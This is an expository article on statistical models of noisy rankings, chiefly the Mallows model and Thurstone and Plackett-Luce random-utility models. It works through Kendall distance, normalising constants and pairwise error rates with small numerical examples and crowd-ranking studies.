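# Noisy rankings and imperfect judges: the Mallows model and random-utility models

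## What does it mean to call a ranking a noisy copy of the true order?

The Mallows model and random-utility models are two families of probability models for rankings. In both, several judges put the same items in order, one order is correct, and each judge's ranking is that order with random mistakes in it. A parameter sets how large the mistakes tend to be. A judge is anyone or anything that produces a ranking, such as a teacher sorting essays by quality, a voter, or a search engine listing web pages. Statisticians, psychologists and voting theorists work with these models. Alimohammadi and Asgari list recommendation systems, voting and the fitting of language models to human preferences among the uses of the Mallows model in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*.

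In *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*, Steyvers, Lee and colleagues collected such rankings by asking 78 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, to put ten rivers in order. Nobody got the order right. The average student had 16.1 of the 45 pairs of rivers the wrong way round. A random order would get 22.5 wrong on average, so the students knew something about rivers, though not much. They did better with ten US presidents, averaging 7.5 wrong pairs, and five students had a perfect list. The experiment had 17 such questions. No student found the correct order on 11 of them, and no two students gave the same answer on 8 of them.

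Because the lists overlap so little, taking the most common answer is a poor way to find the correct one. But the lists are clearly not random, and we can use a probability model to find what they have in common.

### Taste and fact

A ranking of rivers by length can be wrong because each river has an actual length. If the same 78 students had ranked ten songs by how much they liked them, they might also have produced 78 different lists without anyone making a mistake.

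*Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) distinguishes "relativist" and "rationalist" readings of disagreement. On the relativist reading, people differ because their values differ, and a group decision should be a fair compromise. On the rationalist reading, they differ because some of them misperceive the merits of the options, and the group should look for the order most likely to be correct. Young observes that the relativist view dominates modern social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes into decisions, while the field's eighteenth-century founders held the rationalist view as an article of faith. The study of noisy rankings is rationalist. It treats votes as what Conitzer's *The Maximum Likelihood Approach to Voting on Social Networks* calls "noisy estimates of the truth", which requires that there be a correct order to estimate.

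Many real rankings reflect both preferences and uncertain judgments of fact. Conitzer gives the example of a political election, in which voters have different interests but are also unsure of facts such as how hard a candidate would work in office. The wording of the question can determine whether there is a correct answer. Young imagines voters ranking three policies (more police, longer prison sentences, training for ex-convicts) by how much each reduces crime per dollar. That question has a correct answer even if nobody knows it. A voter who ranks longer sentences last out of distaste for prisons is expressing a preference instead of judging how well the policy reduces crime for the money.

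A 1913 review by the psychologist Hollingworth, *Some Characteristics of Judgments of Evaluation*, describes an early attempt to tell taste from fact using rankings alone. A colleague, Wells, had people arrange picture postcards by preference, colours by similarity and weights by heaviness, several times over. Each person's postcard arrangements clustered around a personal average and were more than twice as far from other people's. People's arrangements of the weights differed from their own earlier ones about as much as from other people's, and sometimes more. Wells proposed this comparison as a measure of how subjective a judgment is.

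Hollingworth thought the distinction largely artificial, since people's judgments of any material become less consistent as the differences get smaller. A firm false belief also looks like a taste by Wells's measure, because a student who holds one about the Danube will repeat it at every trial. One has to use the question put to the judges to decide whether a true order exists, before any counting starts.

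### Counting the mistakes

A ranking here is a list of n items from first to last with no ties. The usual measure of the distance between two rankings is the Kendall distance, the number of pairs of items that appear in opposite order in the two rankings.

Suppose the true order of four items is A, B, C, D. In an example from Thurstone's *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, a person ranks four items in the order B, D, A, C, and so in effect makes six comparisons at once, one for each pair.

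| Pair | First in the true order | First in the judge's ranking | Opposite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | yes |
| A and C | A | A | no |
| A and D | A | D | yes |
| B and C | B | B | no |
| B and D | B | B | no |
| C and D | C | D | yes |

The Kendall distance is 3, which is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one list into the other: BDAC, BADC, ABDC, ABCD. With n items there are n(n-1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four items, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. The distance is 0 when the two rankings are identical and reaches its maximum, the number of pairs, when one is the reverse of the other. A judge who ranks at random will, on average, be half the maximum distance from the true order.

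The measure counts a swap at the top of the list the same as a swap at the bottom, and confusing two rivers of nearly equal length the same as confusing two that differ by a thousand kilometres. It also doesn't reflect why a ranking is wrong. When Steyvers and colleagues asked for ten US states in order from west to east, one student's list began with Delaware, Maine and Connecticut and ended with Nebraska, Utah and Oregon. Its distance from the true order was 42 out of a possible 45, the worst score in the group and far worse than guessing, but the student almost certainly knew the map and had the direction backwards.

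### From distances to probabilities

A probability model assigns a probability to every ranking a judge might produce, whereas a distance describes a single ranking after the judge has produced it. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and their probabilities add up to 1. In both the Mallows model and random-utility models, the probability is highest at one ranking, called the central ranking, and falls off around it. In the Mallows model, the probability drops by a constant factor with each unit of distance from the central ranking. In a random-utility model, the judge perceives each item's value with some random error and ranks the items by perceived value. In either model, a "noisy copy" is a random draw from a distribution around the central ranking, and the noise is the spread of that distribution.

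The central ranking need not be the true order. Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) say in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks* that the positions their model assigns to the items represent knowledge that people share, which may or may not match the facts. If most people wrongly think a famous river is longer than an obscure one, their rankings will gather around a wrong order. Something like this may have happened with the ten rivers. Steyvers and colleagues combined the 78 lists by four methods, and the resulting orders still had between 11 and 16 of the 45 pairs wrong. They suggest that perfect reconstructions might take a larger sample. More students would help reduce errors that vary from student to student, but would not correct an error that most students make.

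The models also apply to matters of taste, which is how researchers have usually used them. The central ranking is then a typical preference, and the spread measures how much people's preferences vary. The mathematics is the same whether rankings differ because people have different tastes or because judges make mistakes.

To learn about the true order from the rankings, one runs the model in reverse, by way of the likelihood. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the observed data would have if the hypothesis were true. Young works through the smallest case, with only two options, a and b. A hundred people vote, each of them is right 60 percent of the time, and the result is 55 votes for a and 45 for b. If a is really the better option, the probability of this result is

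C × 0.6⁵⁵ × 0.4⁴⁵,

where C is the number of ways to choose which 55 people vote for a. If b is better, the probability is

C × 0.6⁴⁵ × 0.4⁵⁵.

Both numbers are small, but the first is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times the second. Maximum likelihood means choosing the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, which here is that a is better. The probability that a is better differs from the likelihood because it also depends on what one believed beforehand. Young puts it at 98.3 percent for someone who started out undecided. The same reasoning applies to rankings, with each possible true order as a hypothesis.

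Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if the judges are independent, meaning that once the true order is fixed, one judge's errors don't change the probability of another's. Good independent judges will still produce similar rankings, because they are all aiming at the same order. But if 54 of the 55 voters for a had copied the other one, a would have only one independent vote against b's 45, and the conclusion would flip. Conitzer notes that most work on the maximum likelihood approach assumes independence, although real voters are clearly influenced by the people close to them.

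### Accuracy, consistency and agreement

Three properties of a judge are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how close the judge's rankings are to the true order. Consistency is how close they are to one another when the judge ranks the same items again. Agreement is how close they are to other judges' rankings. Only accuracy requires knowing the true order, which is why people so often measure one of the others instead. Hollingworth wrote that where no objective standard exists, there is "strictly speaking, no measurement of truth or accuracy".

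A judge can have one of these properties and completely lack another. The student who ordered the states from east to west would do so every time with the same misreading, and so would be highly consistent but almost perfectly wrong. A well-informed judge will be accurate but agree with nobody else on a panel if the other members learned their geography from a faulty atlas.

Hollingworth tested whether people who rank more consistently from one trial to the next are also closer to the group's average ranking. In his own experiments, with 10 to 20 observers each, the correlation averaged .07, close to zero. Adding figures he calculated from two other researchers' smaller groups, mostly of five people, raised the average over 12 studies to .19. Among his own results, the only large negative correlation was for jokes. His explanation was that over repeated trials puns and sharp retorts went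 stale while naive jokes gained favour, so the group's ranking moved away from that of anyone who ranked the jokes the same way each time.

These were mostly matters of impression, with no right answers to check against. In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) chose tasks where accuracy can be measured. They had 20 students do mental addition and multiplication under time pressure, and 12 golfers putt at a target. They scored each person on accuracy and on an index that doesn't use the right answers. The index divides how much a person's responses differ between problems by how much they vary on the same problem. The two rankings of people correlated at .46 for arithmetic and .68 for putting. The groups were small, but the correlations are in the expected direction. Weiss and colleagues regard a high score on the index as necessary but not sufficient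 for good performance, since a person can make the same error consistently.

Closeness to the group's average answer tracked accuracy well in both tasks. This is encouraging for anyone who has to evaluate judges without an answer key, but college students can generally add, and the average answer of a competent group is a reasonable approximation of the truth. Weiss and colleagues also point out that people may agree on poor answers.

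### Condorcet, Thurstone and Mallows

Treating votes as fallible evidence goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, whose essay on probability and majority decisions appeared in 1785. Condorcet's voter compares the alternatives two at a time and picks the better one with a fixed probability p, greater than one half. Each comparison is independent of the voter's other comparisons and of everyone else's. Condorcet tried to derive the ranking most likely to be correct from these assumptions. According to Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, he found a new and statistically correct rule, although his argument becomes obscure when there are more than three alternatives. Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, lists complications that Condorcet himself raised, including voters of unequal accuracy, voters who influence one another,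 and voters who act in bad faith.

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, observed that a single person asked to compare the same two weights or handwriting samples on different occasions gives different answers. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he concluded that the perceived magnitude of a thing fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a most common value. The closer two samples' values are, the more often the samples change places. Condorcet's voter, by contrast, is equally likely to be wrong on every pair. Random-utility models grew out of Thurstone's idea. Thurstone also extended his reasoning from one observer judging many times to many observers judging once each. He thought this safe as long as the judges were not divided into camps, each with its own bias about some feature of the samples.

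The third origin is "Non-null ranking models", a 1957 paper in *Biometrika* by Colin Mallows, an English statistician then working at University College London. In the null model of rankings, every order is equally likely, as if all the judges were guessing. Mallows wanted models in which some orders are more likely than others. The model now named after him is essentially Condorcet's model of a voter, changed to produce a complete ranking instead of a set of separate comparisons.

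People use these models to estimate the true order and how good each judge is at finding it. They could score every judge by Kendall distance if they knew the true order, or decide whose rankings to trust if they knew how accurate the judges were, but usually they know neither. *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings* (Lee, Steyvers and Miller, 2014) applied a single model to 23 sets of rankings and estimated both the true order and the judges' accuracy from the rankings alone.

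## How does the Mallows model produce a judge's mistakes?

The Mallows model describes a judge by a central ranking and a single number, the dispersion φ (phi), which lies between 0 and 1. The probability that the judge produces a particular ranking is

P(ranking) = φ^d / Z,

where d is the Kendall distance between that ranking and the central one. Z, the normalising constant, is the sum of φ^d over every possible ranking, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability by φ. When φ is close to 0, the judge almost always reproduces the central ranking. When φ is 1, all rankings are equally probable and the judge is guessing. Some papers write φ^d as e^(−θd), where θ = −ln φ, so that a larger number means a more accurate judge.

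Take three items whose true order is A, B, C, and a judge without any bias, so that the central ranking is the true order. If φ = 0.5, the six possible rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | d | φ^d | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | none | 0 | 1 | 0.381 |
| BAC | A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| ACB | B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| BCA | A and B, A and C | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
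| CAB | A and C, B and C | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| CBA | all three | 3 | 0.125 | 0.048 |

The values of φ^d add up to Z = 2.625, and dividing each value by Z gives the last column. The correct order is eight times as probable as its reverse, but this judge still makes at least one mistake 62 percent of the time.

### Inserting the items one by one

Finding Z by adding up all the weights soon becomes laborious as the list grows. But the sum turns out to equal a short product, with one bracket for each item:

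Z = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1)).

The easiest way to see why is to build the ranking step by step. Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter (2004), in *The Repeated Insertion Model for Rankings*, devised a procedure for this while comparing two models of how people choose subsets, as voters do when they may approve of several candidates. The judge takes the items in their true order and puts each one into a growing list. A goes down first. B then goes either below A, which is right, or above it. When item number i arrives, the list holds i − 1 items, so the new one has i possible places, and it enters at place j with probability

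φ^(i−j) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1)).

The correct place for the new item is the bottom, j = i, because everything already in the list belongs ahead of it. The probability of inserting it at a given place falls by a factor of φ with each step up.

*Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (Lu and Boutilier, 2014) gives a short proof that this procedure produces exactly the Mallows probabilities. When the i-th item is inserted at place j, it is placed ahead of i − j items that should precede it, which creates i − j wrong pairs. Later insertions never change the relative order of the items already there, so the total number of wrong pairs is the Kendall distance d. The product of the insertion probabilities therefore has φ^d as its numerator and the product of brackets as its denominator, which is the same for every ranking. Exactly one series of insertions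 leads to each ranking, and the probabilities of all the series add up to 1, so the product of brackets must be Z.

To produce the ranking B, D, A, C, which has three pairs in the wrong order, the procedure starts with A, then inserts B above it (one wrong pair), C at the bottom (no wrong pairs), and D in second place, ahead of A and C (two wrong pairs). With φ = 0.5, these three insertions have probabilities 1/3, 4/7 and 2/15, which multiply to 0.025. The formula gives the same answer, 0.125 divided by a Z of 4.92.

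For ten items and φ = 0.5, the brackets multiply to about 296, so the judge gets the whole list right roughly once in 300 attempts. Nine lists differ from the correct one by a single swap of neighbours, each half as probable as the perfect list, and far more lists contain several mistakes. The judge still does reasonably well, getting about 7 of the 45 pairs wrong on average, close to what Steyvers and colleagues' students managed with the ten presidents. But far more than one in 300 of those students had a perfect list. A single φ for the whole class wouldn't reproduce this, presumably because some students knew their presidents much better than others.

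Repeated insertion also shows how a longer list affects the judge's mistakes. If someone adds an eleventh item at the end of the true order, the model inserts it into a finished ranking of the first ten, so the probabilities of mistakes among those ten stay the same. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) contrasts this with a normalised version of the model, in which φ rises as the list grows and the judge becomes more likely to swap each existing pair. Which version is more realistic depends on the judge. Someone who knows the lengths of ten rivers can still rank them just as well after an eleventh is added, but a tired examiner with more essays to mark may rank all of them less accurately.

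### Comparing every pair and starting again

Mallows explained the model with a different procedure. The judge compares every pair of items separately, as Condorcet's voter does, and is right with probability p each time. If the answers form a ranking, the judge reports it. If they contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the judge discards all the answers and starts again.

To see that this gives the same probabilities, write N for the number of pairs. A ranking with d wrong pairs needs d mistakes and N − d correct answers, so the chance of obtaining it on a given attempt is

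p^(N−d) × (1−p)^d = p^N × ((1−p)/p)^d.

The factor p^N is the same for every ranking, so it makes no difference to their relative probabilities. What remains is the Mallows formula with

φ = (1−p)/p.

The dispersion φ is therefore the odds of getting a single comparison wrong. A judge with φ = 0.5 is right two times out of three, and one with φ = 0.9 is right only 53 percent of the time. Published derivations define p differently. Lu and Boutilier use it for the probability of a mistake, which inverts the fraction, while Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, use it for the probability of being right, as here.

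The procedure is an implausible description of how people rank items. With three items and p = 2/3, the answers form a consistent ranking on 78 percent of attempts, so a patient judge could manage it. With four items, the rate falls to 43 percent. With ten, it is about one in 280,000, and each attempt takes 45 comparisons, so a judge would need about 12.6 million comparisons on average. Repeated insertion gives the same distribution with one decision per item, which is why Lu and Boutilier prefer it for generating rankings on a computer.

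In *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues show a third way to get the same probabilities, which is to fill the ranking from the top. The item in place j of the true order takes first place with probability proportional to φ^(j−1), and the judge then repeats this with the remaining items. Someone who sees only the finished rankings cannot tell whether the judge compared pairs, inserted items or picked favourites. So when the Mallows model fits a set of rankings well, we learn about the pattern of mistakes but little about the judge's method.

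Elkind and Shah, who call the standard model "somewhat unrealistic", study a version in which the judge doesn't restart after a cycle and cyclic answers are kept. They argue that a cycle need not be a mistake if the items differ in more than one respect. A person comparing three flats on rent, size and location may find that A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. In their version, the true comparisons may form a cycle, and the judge gets each one right independently with probability p, which makes the calculations easier. They point out that Young appears to have used this version when working out Condorcet's most likely winner, although he meant to analyse complete rankings.

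### How often a pair comes out right

Discarding the cycles changes the accuracy of the remaining comparisons. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, warns that the probability of preferring one item to another in a single comparison generally differs from the probability that the finished ranking puts them in that order. In the Mallows model, the two probabilities are equal for neighbours in the true order, but items further apart are ranked in the right order with probability greater than p.

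In the three-item example with p = 2/3, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A has one mistake, so it is twice as common as the opposite cycle, which has two. The mistake in the more common cycle is the comparison of A with C, which is correct in the opposite cycle. Discarding cycles therefore removes more wrong answers than right ones about A and C, which raises the accuracy of that comparison. For A and B, the cycles contain right and wrong answers in a ratio of two to one, the same as in the original comparisons, so discarding them leaves that pair's accuracy unchanged.

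Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, a method for training language models on human preferences, give the general formula and credit it to Mallows's 1957 paper. If two items are k places apart in the true order, the judge puts them in the right order with probability

(k+1)/(1−φ^(k+1)) − k/(1−φ^k).

One can derive it from repeated insertion. Items that come before or after both members of the pair in the true order have no effect on how the two compare, so it is enough to consider the pair and the items between them. In the three-item example, A is on top after the second insertion with probability 2/3 and in second place with probability 1/3. C then has to enter below A. If A is on top, C can go to place 2 or 3, which together have probability 6/7. If A is second, only place 3 will do, and its probability is 4/7. The total is

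2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 16/21 = 0.762.

The formula gives the same result, since 3/0.875 − 2/0.75 is also 0.762. So does the table of six rankings, where A comes before C in ABC, BAC and ACB, with a combined probability of 0.381 + 0.190 + 0.190. For neighbours, k = 1 and the formula gives 2/0.75 − 1/0.5 = 0.667, which is p. The general case uses the same sum, with more places for the first item to occupy.

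| Places apart in the true order | Right at φ = 0.5 | Right at φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.544 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.561 |
| 5 | 0.934 | 0.596 |
| 9 | 0.992 | 0.661 |

A judge with φ = 0.5 gets one in three neighbouring pairs wrong but almost never puts the last of ten items ahead of the first. At φ = 0.9, the judge is barely better than a coin flip on neighbouring pairs and reverses the first and last items a third of the time. These probabilities depend only on φ and the number of places between the two items, so the first and second items are as easy to confuse as the fifth and sixth, however long the list is.

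### What the formula takes for granted

The Mallows model has only φ and a central ranking to adjust, so it treats many different kinds of mistake alike. Elkind and Shah attribute its popularity partly to the convenience of controlling the noise with one parameter. This simplicity relies on assumptions that a particular judge may not satisfy.

The Mallows model has a single central ranking, and probability falls with distance from it, so the model fits poorly when a judge sometimes answers a different question. For a judge with φ = 0.5 centred on the true order, the student's list of US states from east to west, with its 42 wrong pairs, is more than four trillion times less probable than the correct list. It would be an ordinary result for a judge centred on the reverse order. Awasthi and colleagues model two groups with different centres as a mixture of two Mallows models, each with its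 own central ranking and φ. They prove that, with enough rankings, one can recover both centres without knowing which group each ranking came from.

The model also applies one φ to all the items, so it cannot represent a student who knows the rivers of South America well and those of Asia hardly at all. A model that Marden names after Babington Smith is at the opposite extreme. The judge compares pairs and restarts as before, but every pair has its own probability. Ten items then need 45 parameters, and the normalising constant is a sum of 3,628,800 terms with no convenient shortcut. The probabilities can even be circular, with A likely to beat B, B likely to beat C, and C likely to beat A. Mallows simplified this model to one parameter, and later statisticians restored some flexibility by giving each stage of the ranking process its own parameter.

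The size of the difference between two items also has no effect on the judge's mistakes. In Marden's description, the probability that a comparison is correct depends only on which of the two items should come first. The judge therefore confuses the first and second rivers as often as the second and third, even if the first is far longer than all the rest and the next two are almost equal. As the pair probabilities show, two items are more likely to appear in the right order in the finished ranking when they are more places apart in the correct one. Putting a few more rivers between two others would therefore make them easier to order, even though their lengths had not changed.

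The Kendall distance counts swaps at the top and bottom of a ranking alike, so the model makes them equally probable. In the three-item example, the judge puts the right item first 57 percent of the time and the right item last just as often. The judge puts B in its proper place in the middle only 43 percent of the time, because an item there can move in either direction. Many real judges are probably more careful at the top of a list. Search engine users certainly care more about the top, and Kumar and Vassilvitskii object to the Kendall distance for that reason in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*. They argue that moving a highly relevant document should carry a greater penalty than moving an irrelevant one, and that position should count as well.

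Lu and Boutilier describe a weighted Kendall distance that can meet this objection while keeping repeated insertion. Each item has a weight, and the wrong pairs it creates when it enters the list count in proportion to that weight. Heavier weights for the items near the top make mistakes there rarer. The insertion probabilities keep the same form, with a separate φ for each item.

### Other ways of measuring distance

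One can also replace the Kendall distance altogether. The formula φ^d/Z defines a probability model for any measure of distance, and the choice determines which mistakes are common and which are rare. Marden lists several alternatives:

- The Spearman distance takes the difference between each item's place in the two rankings, squares it and adds up the results.
- The footrule adds up the differences without squaring them.
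- The Cayley distance is the smallest number of exchanges that turns one ranking into the other, where an exchange may involve any two items and not only neighbours.
- The Hamming distance is the number of items that are not in their correct place.

We can compare them using three mistakes that a judge might make when ranking ten items. The judge might put the last item first, moving the others down one place. The judge might swap the first and last items and leave the rest alone. Or the judge might swap neighbours throughout the list, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on.

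| Distance | Last item put first | First and last exchanged | Five swaps of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 9 | 17 | 5 |
| Spearman | 90 | 162 | 10 |
| Footrule | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Cayley | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Hamming | 10 | 2 | 10 |

With the Kendall distance, exchanging the first and last items is the least probable of the three mistakes. With the Cayley and Hamming distances it is the most probable, because only two items are out of place and one exchange would correct them. These two distances would suit a judge who knows the order but mixes up two names. They make little sense for a judge who knows only roughly how long the rivers are, because such a judge should rarely mistake the shortest river for the longest. For three items, the Cayley distance makes the reversal CBA as probable as a swap of two neighbours.

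The Spearman distance, by contrast, squares the differences, so one item that is nine places out adds as much distance as 81 items that are one place out. A model based on it describes a judge who makes many small mistakes and very few large ones. The footrule penalizes large mistakes less heavily. It is always between one and two times the Kendall distance, so models based on the two will often disagree only slightly about which rankings are plausible. Values of φ are not comparable across distances. A φ of 0.5 halves the probability for each unit of distance, but the table shows that the same five swaps of neighbours amount to 5 units on one scale and 10 on another.

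Mallows himself treated the Kendall and Spearman distances. According to Chen and colleagues, the statistician Persi Diaconis proposed the general form in 1988, along with other distances such as Cayley's. Mallows derived both of his versions from paired comparisons. Marden explains that Mallows began with a model in which the odds of a correct comparison could depend on which item belongs first and on how many places separate the two. Keeping only the first influence gives the Kendall distance, and keeping only the second gives the Spearman distance. In the Spearman version, the odds of getting a comparison right are 1/φ² for neighbours, 1/φ⁴ for items two places apart and 1/φ⁶ for items three places apart. Distant items are therefore easier to tell apart from the start, whereas in the Kendall version they become easier to tell apart only when the judge discards cycles.

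The Kendall version remains standard largely because its normalising constant, Z, can be written as a product of brackets. The Spearman distance and the footrule have no comparable formula, so for long lists one has to approximate Z. The choice of distance also affects which ranking best represents a group of judges. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, note that the Kemeny ranking has the smallest total Kendall distance to the judges' rankings, while sorting the items by their average place, as the Borda count does, minimises the total Spearman distance.

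None of the five distances reflects how much the items differ, because each depends only on the items' order in the two lists.

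## How do random-utility models produce a judge's mistakes?

In a random-utility model, every item i has a value x_i, such as the length of a river or the quality of an essay. The judge perceives x_i plus a random error and ranks the items by perceived value, highest first. The noise scale σ sets how large the errors tend to be. Unlike in the Mallows model, the judge is more likely to misorder two items with similar values than two with very different ones.

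Suppose A, B and C have the values 2, 1 and 0, and the judge's errors on one occasion are −0.4, +0.9 and +0.2. The judge perceives 1.6, 1.9 and 0.2 and reports B, A, C. The judge makes one error per item, not one per pair, so a single large error can put several pairs in the wrong order. If the judge had overrated C by 2.5 and seen the other two correctly, the ranking would have been C, A, B, with two pairs in the wrong order.

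Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, see two advantages of random-utility models over Condorcet's model of a voter. The chance of a mistake can differ from pair to pair, and the judge never produces a cycle, because the perceived values are numbers and sorting them always gives a ranking.

### Thurstone's model: Gaussian noise

Thurstone's errors follow the Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The judge puts i ahead of j if the difference between the two errors is too small to cancel the difference between the two values. The difference between two independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, with standard deviation σ√2, so if x_i is the larger value, the judge orders the pair correctly with probability

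Φ((x_i − x_j)/(σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. With σ = 1, the judge is right 76 percent of the time about items one unit apart and 92 percent of the time about items two units apart. Halving σ has the same effect as doubling the difference in value.

Thurstone used the formula in reverse, to work out values from comparisons. If a judge prefers one handwriting sample to another in 76 percent of trials, then z is about 0.71, and multiplying by √2 puts the two samples about one σ apart. He considered this version suitable only for "rather coarse scaling" because, unlike his general law, it assumes that every item has the same σ and that the errors on different items are unrelated.

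If each item has its own spread, the denominator becomes √(σ_i² + σ_j²), as in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025). A judge who knows some rivers well but must guess at an obscure one would then put that river near the top of some lists and near the bottom of others.

Errors on different items may also be correlated. Thurstone's example is a judge in a generous mood, who sees more merit than usual in both handwriting samples. The shared part of the error cancels out when the judge compares them. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the judge correctly orders items one σ apart 84 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when the errors are independent. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually good sample makes the one beside it look worse, but he thought this effect was small for handwriting. Most random-utility models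 assume independent errors, which rules out both effects.

### Plackett-Luce: picking items one at a time

The other common choice is Gumbel noise. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, so large overestimates are more common than large underestimates. The probability that an error is below gσ is exp(−exp(−g)). Gumbel noise looks less natural than Gaussian noise, but it gives a very simple way to build the ranking.

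*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a comparison as a race between two items, and the same idea works for a whole list. Give each item the arrival time

T_i = exp(−(perceived value of i)/σ).

A higher perceived value means an earlier arrival, so the order of arrival is the judge's ranking. Substituting the Gumbel formula gives the probability that item i has not arrived by time t:

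P(T_i > t) = exp(−w_i t), where w_i = exp(x_i/σ).

This is an exponential waiting time, like the time until a radioactive atom decays. Such waits are memoryless, meaning that however long item i has already taken, its chance of arriving in the next instant is still proportional to w_i. The first item to arrive is therefore item i with probability w_i divided by the sum of all the weights. The other items' remaining waits have the same distributions as at the start, so second place is decided by a new race among them with the same weights.

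The judge might therefore just as well pick the items one by one, each time choosing among those that remain with odds proportional to exp(x_i/σ). This is the Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce. For three items,

P(A, B, C) = w_A/(w_A + w_B + w_C) × w_B/(w_B + w_C).

With only two items, this model becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which i beats j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j). According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley-Terry model in 1929, calling the weights "playing strengths", and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952.

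Gumbel noise is the only independent, identically distributed noise that produces the Plackett-Luce model. Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that some other distributions give the same probabilities when the judge compares two items at a time, but not when the judge chooses among three.

Suppose items A, B and C have values 2, 1 and 0. With σ = 1, their weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The judge picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665, then picks B over C with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731, so the probability of the correct order is 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. If σ falls to 0.5, the weights become 54.6, 7.39 and 1, and the probability of the correct order rises to 0.763.

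| Ranking | Probability at σ = 1 | Probability at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.486 | 0.763 |
| BAC | 0.216 | 0.115 |
| ACB | 0.179 | 0.103 |
| CAB | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| BCA | 0.029 | 0.002 |
| CBA | 0.024 | 0.002 |

The table shows the effect of the noise's long upper tail. At σ = 1, the judge moves the worst item to the top (CAB) more than twice as often as the best item to the bottom (BCA), even though the values are evenly spaced. With Gaussian noise, these two mistakes would be equally likely.

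Otherwise the two kinds of noise are hard to tell apart. A Gumbel error has a standard deviation of about 1.28σ, so a fair comparison uses a Gaussian with the same spread. At σ = 1, the Gumbel judge then correctly orders two items one unit apart 73 percent of the time, and the Gaussian judge 71 percent. For items two units apart, the figures are 88 and 86 percent. The difference becomes clear only when items are very far apart. At six units, the Gumbel judge reverses the pair about once in 400 rankings and the Gaussian judge about once in 2,000. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) likewise found that simulations with Gaussian noise closely matched exact results for Gumbel noise in predicting a single high-value item's position in a list.

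### Items that are almost equal

Now raise B's value from 1 to 1.9, so that A and B are nearly equal and C is far behind. At σ = 1, a judge with Gumbel noise gets an average of 0.72 of the three pairs wrong. A Mallows judge with φ = 0.386 makes the same number of mistakes on average but distributes them quite differently:

| Pair | Difference in value | Wrong with Gumbel noise | Wrong with Mallows |
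|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 47.5% | 27.9% |
| B and C | 1.9 | 13.0% | 27.9% |
| A and C | 2.0 | 11.9% | 16.7% |

The judge with Gumbel noise orders A and B little better than chance but seldom misplaces C, whereas the Mallows judge has the same error rate for both neighbouring pairs. The Gumbel judge's pattern is surely more plausible when someone ranks rivers by length.

Even a much better judge will often put A and B in the wrong order. If σ falls to 0.5, the error rate for B and C drops from 13 percent to 2, but for A and B only from 47.5 percent to 45. Collecting more rankings helps, but slowly. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) proves that the number of rankings needed to separate two items grows, in the worst case, with the variance of the noise divided by the square of the difference in value.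 Items 0.1 apart therefore take roughly a hundred times as many rankings as items one unit apart.

The Kendall distance counts a swap of two nearly equal items as a full mistake, even though a user of the ranking may not care which comes first. Alovisetti and colleagues instead call a ranking accurate if it reverses only pairs whose values differ by less than some chosen amount. This measure requires knowing the values, or at least assuming that they exist.

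### What rankings cannot tell us about the values

Adding the same number to every value doesn't change the distribution of rankings, because a ranking depends only on which perceived values are larger. Multiplying all the values and σ by the same positive number doesn't change it either, so values of 2, 1 and 0 with σ = 0.5 produce the same distribution as values of 4, 2 and 0 with σ = 1. If we have only one judge's rankings, we can't tell whether the judge is accurate and the items are similar or the judge is careless and the items are very different.

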